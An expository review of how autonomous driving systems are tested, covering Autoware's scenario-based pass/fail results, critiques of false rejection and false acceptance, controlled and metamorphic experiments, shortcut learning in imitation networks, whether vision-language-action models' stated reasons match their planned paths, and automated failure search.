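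Suppose, for example, that half of the covered region has a risk of 1 and a 1% chance of a hidden crash, while the other half has a risk of 4 and a 10% chance. The lower-risk half gets a weight of 80% and the higher-risk half 20%, so the confidence is 1 − (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10) = 97.2%. With equal weights, it would be 94.5% and miss the target. The weighting is defensible if easy cases are the common ones on the road, but it lets good results in easy cases offset doubts about hard ones.

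A bigger problem is that, in their worked cut-in example, Liu and colleagues simply assume that the probability of no hidden failure around a passed case is 1. This makes *p* zero throughout the covered region, so the formula returns 100% after the first pass. The 95% must therefore refer to something else, presumably the share of the parameter space that the neighbourhoods cover. If so, it measures how thoroughly the tester has sampled on the assumption that there are no failures near a passed case, and provides no evidence for that assumption.

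### What Autoware passed and failed

Autoware passed six of the 14 competencies. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision. Its last column shows the verdicts from the first version of the study, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Competency | Cases | Runs with a collision | 2026 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
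| Another car cuts in | 36 | 0% | Pass | Fail |
| Following a car | 40 | 0% | Pass | Pass |
| Car in the next lane drifts over | 36 | 0% | Pass | Fail |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 51 | 71.2% | Fail | Fail |
| Another car turns left across the path | 99 | 55.6% | Fail | Fail |
| ADS turns left across traffic | 91 | 2.6% | Fail | Pass |
| Another car turns right in front | 72 | 2.8% | Fail | Fail |
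| ADS turns right | 37 | 32.4% | Fail | Fail |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% | Fail | Fail |
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass | Pass |
| ADS joins a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% | Fail | Pass |
| Another car joins the roundabout | 74 | 45.9% | Fail | Fail |
| Stopped car partly blocks the lane | 84 | 0% | Pass | Pass |
| Traffic light turns yellow | 40 | 0% | Pass | Pass |

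Of the 2,349 runs, 511 ended in a collision. With no other traffic, Autoware drove slowly, at about 30 km/h on the straight stretches and 18 km/h in the pedestrian tests.

The total was also six in 2025, but Autoware then went from failing to passing two competencies and from passing to failing two others. The increase in left turns across traffic from 53 cases to 91 may explain part of this. The number of cases does not explain the change at the roundabout, where Autoware passed 40 cases in 2025 and failed four of 40 a year later, or with the car turning right in front, where the failed cases dropped from 39 of 72 to three. Both versions of the study describe the software as the latest version of Autoware, so the cause could be an update, a change in the test set-up or variation between runs. Whatever the cause, a 2025 certificate for joining roundabouts would have been out of date by October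 2026.

### Too little braking, and too much

Pass/fail results alone give engineers little information, so the test also grades how the ADS behaved. The group measures quantities such as the smallest time to collision and the clearance left in each run, then uses the worst measurement to place the run in one of five classes from "aggressive" to "ultra-conservative". A separate diagnosis compares when and how hard the ADS braked with what the situation required.

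In all 108 cut-in runs, Autoware's average deceleration was between 1.65 and 2.07 m/s², although the braking required ranged from 0.11 to 4.88 m/s². It therefore braked too hard for gentle cut-ins and too little for the most demanding one, where it avoided a collision despite braking at less than half the calculated rate. When following another car, it typically kept a gap of 8.5 seconds, while Liu and colleagues class 0.9 to 2.2 seconds as normal. They count such caution as a fault because it slows traffic and makes other drivers more likely to hit the ADS from behind.

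Autoware avoided pedestrians much more reliably at a crosswalk than away from one. At a crosswalk, it began to brake 0.6 to 1.5 seconds after the pedestrian stepped out and had no collisions in 150 runs. Away from a crosswalk and at the same speed, it took 1.0 to 3.1 seconds in the runs where it braked, and it hit the pedestrian in 78 of 99 runs. In three of these cases that were low-risk, it braked reasonably hard but only after 2.2 to 3.1 seconds, by which time it had travelled at least 11 metres. Liu and colleagues had noted in 2025 that Autoware failed to recognise a pedestrian's intention outside a crosswalk. An examiner who tested only at the crosswalk would have certified Autoware's ability to brake for pedestrians without learning that it depended on a marked crosswalk.

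Averages can also hide a fault. In the 36 right-turn collisions, Autoware's average braking was close to what the situation required, but it braked very gently in the first half of each run (typically about 0.5 m/s²) and hard only in the last second or so before contact. Liu and colleagues conclude that average deceleration alone is not enough to judge braking.

Autoware's most consistent failure was not steering away from an oncoming car, which it did not do in any of 153 runs. It stayed in the middle of its lane and at most braked. It collided in 109 runs, and in 62 of those it slowed by no more than 1 m/s.

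### Which system took the test

To simplify the tests, the group bypassed Autoware's perception component and gave it the true position of every object. This makes the failures easier to interpret. Autoware had the pedestrian's exact position when it hit them, so the fault must lie in prediction, planning or control rather than perception. It also means that the six passes only show how Autoware drives with perfect perception.

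This is a serious limit for a report about learned systems, because perception is the component of a modular design that developers most often build from neural networks. It is harder to establish how much of the rest was trained. In another part of the study, Autoware stopped needlessly at a green light. Liu and colleagues traced this to a prediction component that ignored traffic lights, which the Autoware manual listed as a known limitation. A documented gap of this kind looks more like ordinary software than a trained network. The results are probably best read as a demonstration of the method on a partly conventional planner, not as evidence about how learned driving systems fail.

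On the physical track, the group tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5, a more clearly learned system, which drove using its own cameras and software. They added only a precise positioning unit so that the test equipment could track the car. The other road users were a dummy car and a dummy child, each mounted on a robotic platform low enough to drive over. Each platform adjusted its movement to the Tesla's until distance and speed matched the planned test case, then carried out its manoeuvre.

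Liu and colleagues ran five cases of a car turning left across the Tesla's path and five of a child crossing away from a crosswalk, with at least one case at each risk level. The Tesla passed all ten. These are two of the competencies that Autoware failed most often, and the Tesla had to detect the obstacles itself. But Autoware faced 99 and 33 cases, three times each, and a sample of five would miss most failures as rare as those in its left turns. Ten passes set only a loose upper limit on the failure rate, and the group presents the track tests as proof that the method works on a commercial car, not as an assessment of Tesla. The Tesla software tested, version 12.5.5, is also long out of date.

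### Failures that prove nothing, and passes that prove nothing

A collision counts against the ADS in this test even if the other driver caused it. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) think this is a mistake that much of the field makes. They call it *false rejection*, which means failing an ADS for not handling a situation that it could not be expected to handle under the conditions it was designed for. They assume that those conditions include other road users obeying the traffic rules, so they would not hold the ADS responsible if a car on a side road ran a stop sign and hit it.

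The error is common in tests that use computer-controlled cars to provoke crashes. Li and colleagues collect several counts from other researchers. In a manual review of 192 accidents produced by one such tool, the provoking car was at fault in 151. When the other cars were placed at random and drove at constant speed, they were at fault in all 1,109 accidents. Even in the CARLA Leaderboard, a widely used simulation benchmark, 25 of 104 accidents could not be attributed to the ADS.

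The Michigan test avoids the crudest form of this error by leaving out infeasible cases, but it includes drivers who break the rules. By ordinary priority rules, the other car was in the wrong in four of the eight competencies that Autoware failed: the oncoming car in its lane, the cars turning left and right in front of it, and the car forcing its way into the roundabout. Those four account for 382 of the 511 collisions, about three-quarters. In two of the roundabout cases, Autoware had already passed the merging point when it braked and the other car hit it from behind.

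Li and colleagues' rule would discard all of those results, which goes too far. Human drivers must cope with people who cut across them, and an ADS that cannot do so will hurt its passengers no matter who is liable. In the left-turn competency, 39 of 96 low-risk runs ended in a collision, although moderate braking or acceleration would have prevented it. Failing Autoware for those collisions hardly seems a false rejection. At the other extreme, the other car sometimes began its turn when Autoware was within 1.3 metres of the crossing point. Stopping in that distance from 18 km/h would take 9.6 m/s², more than the tyres can deliver, so Autoware had to accelerate to avoid a collision. A collision there is much weaker evidence of incompetence. The share of collisions at each risk level is therefore more informative than the single verdict.

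The opposite error is *false acceptance*, a pass that the ADS did nothing to earn. Li and colleagues give the example of an ADS joining a main road as another car approaches the same merging point. Let the ADS be at distance *x*ₑ with speed *v*ₑ and the other car at distance *x*ₐ with speed *v*ₐ. Both drive on at constant speed, and they can collide only if both are within a distance *d* of the merging point at the same time, that is, if

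|*x*ₑ/*v*ₑ − *x*ₐ/*v*ₐ| ≤ *d*/*v*ₑ + *d*/*v*ₐ.

At equal speeds this reduces to |*x*ₑ − *x*ₐ| ≤ 2*d*. With *d* = 5 m, an ADS that ignores other traffic passes every case in which the two distances differ by more than 10 m. A tester who picks starting positions at random will get many such passes. Li and colleagues call a case irrelevant if the ADS can satisfy the pass criterion without changing its speed. They distrust published figures for accidents per kilometre for the same reason, because these do not show how many conflicts the car had to resolve.

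Leaving out trivial cases helps prevent unearned passes, but Autoware's results still contain some. Autoware avoided the pedestrian crossing away from the crosswalk in 21 runs. In 15 of those, it simply reached the crossing point before the pedestrian. These 15 runs came from five cases, and in three of them Autoware began to brake only when its front was more than three metres past that point. Of the 44 runs in which it avoided the oncoming car, 24 ended before the two cars had reached each other. Autoware failed both competencies anyway, so these passes did not change the verdicts. In a competency with fewer collisions, unearned passes like these could count towards a certificate.

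Li and colleagues also warn that an ADS can pass by being too timid, for example by always giving way at an empty junction. The Michigan verdict is open to this objection, since Autoware passed the car-following test with its gap of 8.5 seconds. The five behaviour classes record this timidity but do not affect whether the system passes.

### Whether a hard pass implies an easy one

Testers save effort by concentrating on hard scenarios, assuming that a system that handles those will also handle easier ones. Li and colleagues call this property *rationality* and argue that testers take it for granted. They define one scenario as easier than another on the same road layout if every course of action that is safe in the harder scenario is also safe in the easier one. The easier scenario may have other safe courses of action too.

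An ADS that passes a harder test can still fail an easier one. A rational ADS would pass both, because it could repeat the action that worked, but an ADS may choose a worse one. Suppose an ADS is waiting to join a main road. When an approaching car is 30 metres away, it waits and passes the test. When the car is 60 metres away, it pulls out because the gap is longer, accelerates too slowly and is hit, although waiting would have been safe again.

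The second property is *determinacy*. If an ADS completes a manoeuvre from a given starting state, it should also complete it when the test starts from any state it passed through on the way. Suppose the ADS begins a merge 80 metres from the junction, is travelling at 50 km/h when 40 metres remain, and merges successfully. A new test that starts at the 40-metre point, with the same speed and the other cars in the same state, should also succeed. Without determinacy, a tester cannot treat a situation as already covered, because the outcome depends on more than the situation.

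Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots in simple conflicts where the autopilot had to give way, and report that most lacked essential properties. They conclude that testing cannot currently give strong enough guarantees of these properties.

This casts doubt on the assumption that a system that passes one case will also pass neighbouring cases. That assumption differs from rationality, because neighbouring cases are not always easier, but the Michigan test relies on something close to rationality when it spaces its test points. The points are furthest apart in the low-risk region, where a rational system would be safest. An irrational system may fail there, and those failures are the most likely to fall between two test points.

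Autoware's results are mixed. When it joined a roundabout, all eight collisions happened in runs that started with less time to spare than any run without a collision. Similarly, all six collisions with cars turning right in front of it happened in runs that required harder braking than any run without a collision. In these two competencies, the failures were in the most difficult runs, as expected under the method, and a pass does seem to be evidence that Autoware can handle easier cases.

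The pedestrian results were quite different. Away from a crosswalk, Autoware collided in 73% of high-risk runs, 89% of medium-risk runs and 78% of low-risk runs, so the grading by required braking hardly predicted the outcome. Some of these cases cannot be ranked under the definition of rationality, so this is not strictly a failure of rationality. Driving on at the same speed was safe in a few of the high-risk cases, where the car got past first, and led to a collision in many of the low-risk ones. But the neighbour assumption uses the braking grades to determine how far a pass extends, and the grades were a poor guide to that here.

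When the cars were turning right, passing a case once did not always mean passing it again. Liu and colleagues describe one case that Autoware failed in the first run, which started with a time to collision of 1.25 seconds, because it did not brake. In the other two runs, which started at 1.26 to 1.28 seconds, it braked and passed. Another case ended in a pass in the first run and collisions in the next two. Running each case three times reveals some of this variation, but a case with a one-in-three chance of collision will still produce three passes in three independent runs about 30% of the time, since (2/3)³ ≈ 0.30.

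A tester could check the neighbour assumption by running extra cases between those already passed, especially in the low-risk region, and counting the failures. That would give *p* in the confidence formula a measured value. Li and colleagues instead recommend that developers design autopilots to be rational and determinate from the outset. Testing would then become much simpler, because the hardest manageable cases would stand in for the rest. With hand-written planning software, a developer can at least try to write one consistent rule for when to wait and when to go. It is less clear how to train a network to have either property, or how anyone would confirm that it does except by running more tests.

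## Experiments that change one thing at a time

In the Michigan group's tests, Autoware often hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk and never hit one at a crosswalk. This suggests that its braking depends on the painted stripes, but the group ran a separate set of cases for each situation, so other differences between the two sets could have contributed. To find out whether the stripes matter, a tester would run the same scene with and without them, changing nothing else.

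Utesch and colleagues proposed applying this method from experimental psychology to driving systems. The tester varies one factor, such as how much of a pedestrian a parked van hides, the colour of the pedestrian's coat or the wear on the lane markings, and keeps speeds, positions, weather and software version the same. The tester runs each setting many times and compares the reactions. If the reactions differ clearly more between settings than between repeats of the same setting, the factor caused the difference.

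On the road, for example, the brake lights of a car ahead come on just as it slows down, so an observer of ordinary traffic cannot tell which of the two a system reacts to. In a simulator, the tester can make the car slow down exactly as before but with its brake lights off. A system that now brakes later relies partly on the lights, while one that brakes at the same moment probably measures the shrinking gap.

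Changing only one thing can be difficult. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes a near miss from a simulated drive and reruns it after changing the nearest road user's steering or replacing its vehicle model. In one example, the replacement car is faster and a collision follows. This is a useful way to find failures, but it doesn't show whether the system reacts to a vehicle's appearance, because the speed changed too.

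### Response curves

Many factors come in degrees, so the tester can measure how the reaction changes along a scale. Suppose *x* is the percentage of a pedestrian's body that the camera can see past a parked van. The tester counts how often the system brakes at each of several values of *x* and fits the curve

P(brake) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*x* − *a*)/*b*)).

Here *a* is the visibility at which the system brakes in half of the runs, and *b* describes how gradually the braking rate changes. The rate rises from 10% to 90% over a visibility range of about 4.4*b*.

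Suppose two invented systems both have *a* = 40, so each brakes in half of runs when 40% of the pedestrian is visible. The first has *b* = 5 and brakes in 10% of runs at 29% visibility and in 90% at 51%. The second has *b* = 15 and needs 73% visibility to reach the same 90%. The tester can then repeat the series with the pedestrian in a dark coat. If *a* rises from 40 to 55, 15 percentage points more of the pedestrian must be visible for the system to brake in half of runs.

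Such curves take many runs. If the system brakes in 50% of runs at one setting, the margin of error is about plus or minus 22 percentage points with 20 runs and about 10 with 100. The repeats have to differ a little, for example by a few centimetres in the starting position, because a deterministic simulator would otherwise produce the same run 100 times. The formula assumes that the system almost always brakes once *x* is high enough. If the system fails to brake for one pedestrian in 20, however visible, the formula needs a third parameter for the maximum braking rate.

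### Two factors together

A test that varies only one factor can miss the system's dependence on something else in the scene. In the following invented experiment, the tester varies both the pedestrian and the painted crossing and runs each combination 100 times.

| | Pedestrian steps out | No pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Painted crossing | Brakes in 96 runs | Brakes in 12 runs |
| No crossing | Brakes in 38 runs | Brakes in 2 runs |

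A pedestrian raises the braking rate from 12% to 96% where there is a crossing, an increase of 84 percentage points. The 12% means that the system also brakes for some empty crossings. Where there is no crossing (bottom row), a pedestrian raises the rate by only 36 points. The difference of 48 points is the *interaction*, the amount by which the effect of one factor depends on the other. A tester who worked only at the crossing could reasonably conclude that the system brakes for pedestrians, but would miss how much smaller the effect is without a crossing.

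A factorial experiment varies several factors together to test whether they interact. The number of combinations grows quickly, as it does in a scenario suite, so testers have to decide beforehand which factors could plausibly interact.

The experiment shows that the paint affects braking in this scene, but not why. The system might predict that people near a crossing are about to walk, or a person might be easier to detect on camera against white stripes, and the two causes would need different repairs.

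### Comparing two runs when no one knows the right answer

Experiments of this kind can also get round the difficulty of choosing an oracle. Nobody can say exactly how many degrees a car should steer at a given moment in a bend. But the angle should hardly change if the sky turns from blue to grey. *Metamorphic testing* checks a relation of this kind between two runs. If *f* is the system, *x* the original scene and *T* a change that should not matter, the test is

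|*f*(*T*(*x*)) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest difference that the tester will accept.

Two projects from 2018 made the idea popular for driving networks. DeepTest, by Tian, Pei, Jana and Ray, applied blur, fog, rain, rotation and similar changes to road images and compared the steering angles produced by networks from a public Udacity competition. DeepRoad, by Zhang and colleagues, used a generative network to redraw road scenes in rain or snow. Both reported thousands of inconsistent outputs. These were open-loop tests of networks that only steered, so a large difference on one image did not show that a car would have left its lane.

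The relation that testers expect between the original result and the changed one can be wrong. A careful driver slows down in thick fog, so a test that adds thick fog should not expect the speed to stay the same. Mirroring the camera image should reverse the steering on an empty one-way road, but on a two-way street it puts the car on the wrong side. A system can also satisfy a relation while driving badly. One that never notices pedestrians will react the same way whether a pedestrian's coat is red or black. Testers can guard against this by also making a change that should affect the driving, such as removing the pedestrian.

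### Shortcuts in networks that imitate drivers

*Shortcut learning* means that a network relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in its training data but is not the reason for it. Networks that learn by imitation are prone to this because recordings of driving contain the effects of the driver's actions as well as their causes.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with an imagined car whose camera sees the dashboard. A light there comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking from the light and learn little about pedestrians. When the network drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, and it brakes only when the light is on.

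De Haan and colleagues used two standard control tasks and three Atari games. They trained networks of identical design on the same demonstrations, but one version also received the previous action, which appeared in the games as a small symbol on the screen. Both versions predicted held-out demonstrations with almost no error. When the networks had to act themselves, the version with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it predicted the demonstrations better than the other version but still scored lower.

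The same pattern appears in earlier results by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's recent positions predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't. When it drove in the game, however, it covered about half the distance and had more interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and more collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The collision comparison is the least certain because the counts varied widely between runs. A tester who scored only the predictions against recordings would have chosen the worse driver.

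These comparisons show that extra information did harm, but not which part of the history the network misused. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identifies the previous action as a common source of the problem. A driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a fraction of a second later, so a network can achieve a low error by repeating the driver's last action as shown in the history.

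De Haan and colleagues' remedy is itself an experiment on behaviour. A scene with *n* separate factors has 2ⁿ sets of factors that might drive the expert's decisions. The researchers train one network that can use any of these sets while ignoring the other factors. Then they let it act with different sets, score the results and keep the set that does best. Alternatively, they choose the set by asking the expert what to do in the situations where the network's actions differ most between sets.

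*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) looks for shortcuts in simulated city driving. Its NoCrash benchmark tests each of 25 routes with empty streets, regular traffic and dense traffic, and any collision above a fixed force ends the attempt. In its training town, the paper's best network completed 97% of the routes on empty streets and 42% in dense traffic. In a new town with new weather, it completed 90% and 24%.

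Some attempts failed because the car stopped and never set off again. A stationary car in the training data nearly always stays stationary in the next instant, for example at a red light, so a network can learn that zero speed means no throttle. Codevilla and colleagues call this the *inertia problem*. The share of attempts in which the car stood still with no throttle for at least the last eight seconds grew as they increased the training data from 2 hours to 100. The extra hours presumably contained the same correlation and so reinforced the shortcut.

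A change to the training supports this explanation. The team trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image as an additional task, so that it would depend less on the speed reading. In the new town, the completion rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. The most direct test would be to show the network the same image of a clear road with different speed readings. If it applied the throttle at 10 km/h and not at zero, the speed reading would be the cause.

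*GABRIL* (2025) still describes this kind of confusion as common in neural networks. It trains the network with records of where people look, so that the network attends to the same things.

### Whether a stated reason is the real one

Some newer driving models, called *vision-language-action models*, take in camera images, write a short text that describes the situation and explains each action (for instance, that the car will stop for a pedestrian), and then plan a path. If these texts were reliable, testers could read what a model bases its actions on instead of inferring it.

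Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four vision-language-action driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the images fixed, edited the text each model had written and let the model plan again from the edited version. One edit deleted the text and another changed the decision, for example from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right. Because a model might react to any change of wording, they also measured the effect of a paraphrase and subtracted it. For comparison, they measured how far the planned path moved when they blanked the cameras.

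The table shows the average shift of the planned path in metres. For scenes where the unedited text described an upcoming move to the left or right, the last column shows how often the path ended on that side. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are datasets of recorded driving.

| Model and data | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Path matched text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.37 | 187 of 202 |
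| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 | Too few scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 | 71 of 155 |

The edits suggest that the text influences the path less in AutoVLA than in Alpamayo-1.5, even though comparing texts with paths alone would favour AutoVLA. AutoVLA's path nearly always matched its text, but rewriting the decision in the text moved the path less than deleting the text did. The text and the path most likely have a common cause. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which together with the images could produce both the text and the turn without the text influencing the turn.

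Alpamayo-1.5 responded much more to the meaning of its text. Even so, rewriting the decision in the text moved the planned path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did, and deleting the text moved it no further than paraphrasing it did. It seems that a contrary text can change this model's path, but the model can plan nearly the same path without any text.

Its match rate of 46% is no better than chance, although the measure may partly explain the low rate. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended, and in their examples from Alpamayo-1.5, the stated plan is a small nudge around an obstacle. A car that nudges left on a road that bends right can easily end up to the right of where it started.

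In a second experiment, the researchers left the text alone and erased the object it named from the images, along with the object's shadow and reflections. They did this with three of the four models, for 104 to 164 objects per model. The new texts never treated the erased object as present, so this part of the explanation did depend on the images. The planned paths did not always change with the texts. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original text described a nudge to the right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, the new text described a nudge to the left for a different vehicle, but the planned path stayed almost the same.

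Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, instead used an image generator to add hazards such as a fire, an oncoming car or a falling cyclist to 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 responded appropriately in its text in 16.9% of cases and in its path in 15.4%, but the two responses were consistent with each other in only 4.6%. For example, when a cyclist appeared, its text described yielding, but the model steered without slowing down.

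A model that Foutter and colleagues had trained to keep its text and actions consistent reached 7.6%. They describe this as 1.6 times the rate of Alpamayo-1.5, but the difference is about five scenes against three, out of 66. None of the models had seen generated images in training, so the low rates could come from the artificial images as well as from weak reasoning. The same family of AI models also added the hazards to the images and scored the responses. The researchers treat the figures as a sign of direction rather than a measure of driving ability.

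Training a model to reason can also change its behaviour without improving its understanding. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained five models on accident videos, once with and once without a step in which the model explains what would have prevented the accident. With this step, one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, chose to stop in 45.7% of the cases that called for it, up from 21.7% without it. This increase may not reflect better judgement, because the share of cases in which the model correctly kept its speed fell from 59.3% to 45.1%.

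The same happened when the model had to say whether a video contained an accident. After the training, it recognised more of the real accidents (75.6%, up from 60.9%) but correctly identified fewer of the harmless videos (32.6%, down from 49.4%). The average of the two rates changed little, from 55% to 54%. The training lowered *a*, the amount of evidence the model needs, without making the response curve steeper. A test made up only of emergencies would have shown an improvement, because it would have missed the drop in accuracy on harmless videos.

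### Building a model of the system from its reactions

Each experiment lets testers answer one question about the system. They can also combine many of the system's reactions into a simpler model of it and use that model to predict how it will react in new cases.

*Automata learning* suits systems that switch between a limited number of states. For example, when the car ahead drives off, a hypothetical cruise control might follow by itself after a brief stop but wait for the driver to press a button after a ten-second stop. The last event is the same in both runs but the reaction differs, so the system must be in a different state after a long stop than after a short one. The learning program finds such differences by running sequences of events, each from a fresh start, and draws a diagram of the states and the events that lead from one to another.

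The classic procedure, Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, uses two kinds of query. A *membership query* checks how the system responds to one sequence. An *equivalence query* checks whether the diagram matches the system for all sequences, and the algorithm uses any mismatch to revise the diagram. *Beyond Pass/Fail* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025) reviews 52 papers on testing software in this way and describes free tools, including LearnLib and AALpy. It traces the field to Budd and Angluin's 1982 idea that a set of tests is adequate if the model inferred from it is equivalent to the system.

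Testers cannot answer an equivalence query directly for a black box, so they run many more sequences and stop when they find no mismatch. If they knew the maximum number of states, a finite set of sequences could settle the question, but nobody has a useful limit on that number for a network that takes in camera images. Testers also have to reduce continuous traffic to a short list of events, and the diagram cannot represent anything missing from that list.

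For continuous behaviour such as following another car, testers can fit a control formula. A researcher in Hungary did this with the adaptive cruise control of a mid-range 2018 car, which is a driver-assistance system, not an ADS. The car followed another at low speed until the lead car slowed down. In different runs, the two cars overlapped by 100%, 50%, 25% or 10% of their width. The researcher fitted three textbook formulas, which keep a constant distance, a constant time gap or a time gap that varies with speed. Their outputs correlated with the recorded speeds at 97.5%, 98% and 99.5%.

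The best-fitting formula then served as a baseline for how the system behaves when it works properly. At 100% and 50% overlap, the real car behaved much as the formula predicted. At 10%, it sometimes braked too little or accelerated slightly, and the driver had to step in. The comparison revealed a weakness without access to the software, but the formula was fitted to speeds of 30 km/h and below, so it is weak evidence about motorway driving.

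When the results are pass or fail, a program can turn them into rules. A *decision tree* tries every factor and every threshold, chooses the split that best separates failures from passes, and then repeats this within each group. For the Hungarian car it might produce "the driver may have to intervene if the overlap is 25% or less". An engineer can read this rule and look for cases that contradict it. But the program finds associations, which may not be causes. If the tester had happened to run all the low-overlap cases at dusk, the light would separate failures from passes equally well, and the tester would need runs with low overlap at noon to tell which factor mattered.

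### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

The main objection to all these methods is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour in every case a tester has tried. *CIVIL* (2025), a study of robot learning, gives the example of a robot trained to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may have learned to find the cup, or to find the bowl and reach beside it, and it succeeds either way. If the test scenes also keep the bowl next to the cup, repeating the test will not show which one it learned.

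The Hungarian results show the same difficulty. All three formulas fitted the recorded speeds at 97.5% or better, although they represent different rules for keeping a distance. The best-fitting formula also has more adjustable constants than the others, which alone could explain its slightly better fit.

A tester who can name two possible mechanisms can usually find a case where they would produce different behaviour. Moving the bowl distinguishes them for the robot. For the cruise control, the tester could change the speed. A rule that keeps a constant distance of 8.3 m and one that keeps a one-second gap leave the same distance at 30 km/h, but at 100 km/h the first still leaves 8.3 m and the second leaves 27.8 m. In the invented crossing experiment, the tester could put white stripes on a wall behind the pedestrian to improve the contrast without suggesting a place to cross. If braking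 improved as much as it did with a real crossing, contrast would be the better explanation.

This reply is partly convincing, but each new test rules out only the alternatives somebody has thought of. Other functions will always fit all the cases tested so far. Foutter and colleagues make the same point about a model's stated reasons. The text could agree with the scene and the model's actions every time, even if the actions came from a path through the network that bypassed the text. Consistency is therefore necessary for an honest explanation, but it does not prove that the explanation is honest.

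Evidence from inside the system can narrow down the possible explanations for a test result. ORION's design helps explain why rewriting its decision had no effect, since its planner takes an internal signal from the language model rather than the written text. At Motional, engineers first found a possible explanation in the planner's internal labels, then checked it by removing the traffic cone.

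Oh and Lee compared behaviour with internals more systematically. They masked objects in accident videos, including some that had caused the accident and some that had not. People changed their decision only when a cause was masked, whereas the models changed theirs about equally often for both kinds of object. This suggests that the models had not identified the causes. Oh and Lee then examined *attention*, the weights a network gives to different parts of an image, and found no meaningful difference between models with and without the added reasoning step. Both results are consistent with their conclusion that the step changed which words and actions the models chose but not how they used the images.

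Attention is fairly weak evidence, however. A large weight shows that information from part of an image entered a calculation, but not that it changed the decision, and two networks could attend to the same places and use the information differently. Changing an internal signal and seeing whether the path changes would be a stronger test. Manalu and colleagues did this for the text, the only intermediate step that people can read. To do the same for most signals in a driving network, an experimenter would first have to find out what they represent.

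Even a well-supported explanation of a network's behaviour may apply only to that network. Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks with the same design, data and settings, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. One network often ran into other vehicles, apparently because it had learned a less general way of braking. The other crashed less but kept stopping when nothing was in the way. A tester who had worked out how the first network brakes would have to study the second from scratch.

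## Automated search for failures

To design an experiment, a tester must already suspect something, such as that the system depends on painted crossings. When nobody has a suspicion, a program can search for test cases that the system fails, and engineers can then investigate those cases. The search usually runs in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, and most methods treat the driving system as a black box.

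### One round of the search

Take a motorway cut-in with the ADS at 90 km/h. The program controls the gap and the other car's speed, and repeats four steps (the results here are invented):

1. It picks values, say a gap of 40 m and a speed of 70 km/h.
2. It runs the simulation with the system under test driving its own car.
3. It scores how close the run came to failure. A common score is the smallest distance between the two cars, here 25 m.
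4. It uses the scores so far to choose the next values. If a gap of 30 m brings the smallest distance down to 16 m, even shorter gaps are worth trying.

Random testing doesn't use scores in step 4. A pass/fail oracle alone can't guide the search, because a run that missed the other car by 10 cm and one that missed it by 50 m both count as passes.

### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search works on a population of test cases. It changes them at random, runs them, keeps those with the best scores and changes those again. Some versions also combine the parameters of two high-scoring cases.

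*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han et al., 2026) searched this way for faults in the planner of Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source ADS. The planner is conventional software that sorts each situation into one of 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign. Combining 30 transitions between scenes with typical manoeuvres of one other vehicle gave 712 starting cases. The search then varied that vehicle's position, speed and manoeuvre. A run failed if Apollo hit something, stood still for too long or did not complete a mission such as pulling over in an emergency.

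Apollo failed 520 of 20,635 cases. At most 113 of the failures were collisions. In the rest, Apollo got stuck or did not follow its instructions.

In a separate comparison of nine hours per method, the full tool found ten distinct faults and random testing found four. The tool found seven when either its systematic starting cases or its evolutionary search was removed, so the choice of starting cases seems to have mattered as much as the evolution. Kim and colleagues report no repeat runs, so differences of this size could partly be luck. Random testing found nothing new after the third hour, although at least six faults remained, and a tester with only those results might have concluded that testing was complete.

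The score may also have made the search less effective. It combines three averages over the whole run: the distance to the other vehicle, the offset from the lane centre and the angle to the lane. A brief near miss barely changes the average distance. A car that follows another at 10 m throughout therefore scores as more dangerous than one that stays 50 m away for most of the run and then misses the other vehicle by a few centimetres.

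### Falsification

Falsification searches for a run that breaks a formal safety rule. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the standard definition. For a simulation model M and a rule φ, the task is to find a starting state x₀ and an input signal u such that the run M(x₀, u) violates φ. In a driving test, u could be another car's steering and acceleration over time.

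Testers often write the rule in *signal temporal logic*, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to conditions on measured quantities. Every run then has a *robustness* ρ, a signed margin that is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it violates the rule. For the rule that the gap d must always exceed 2 m,

ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 2).

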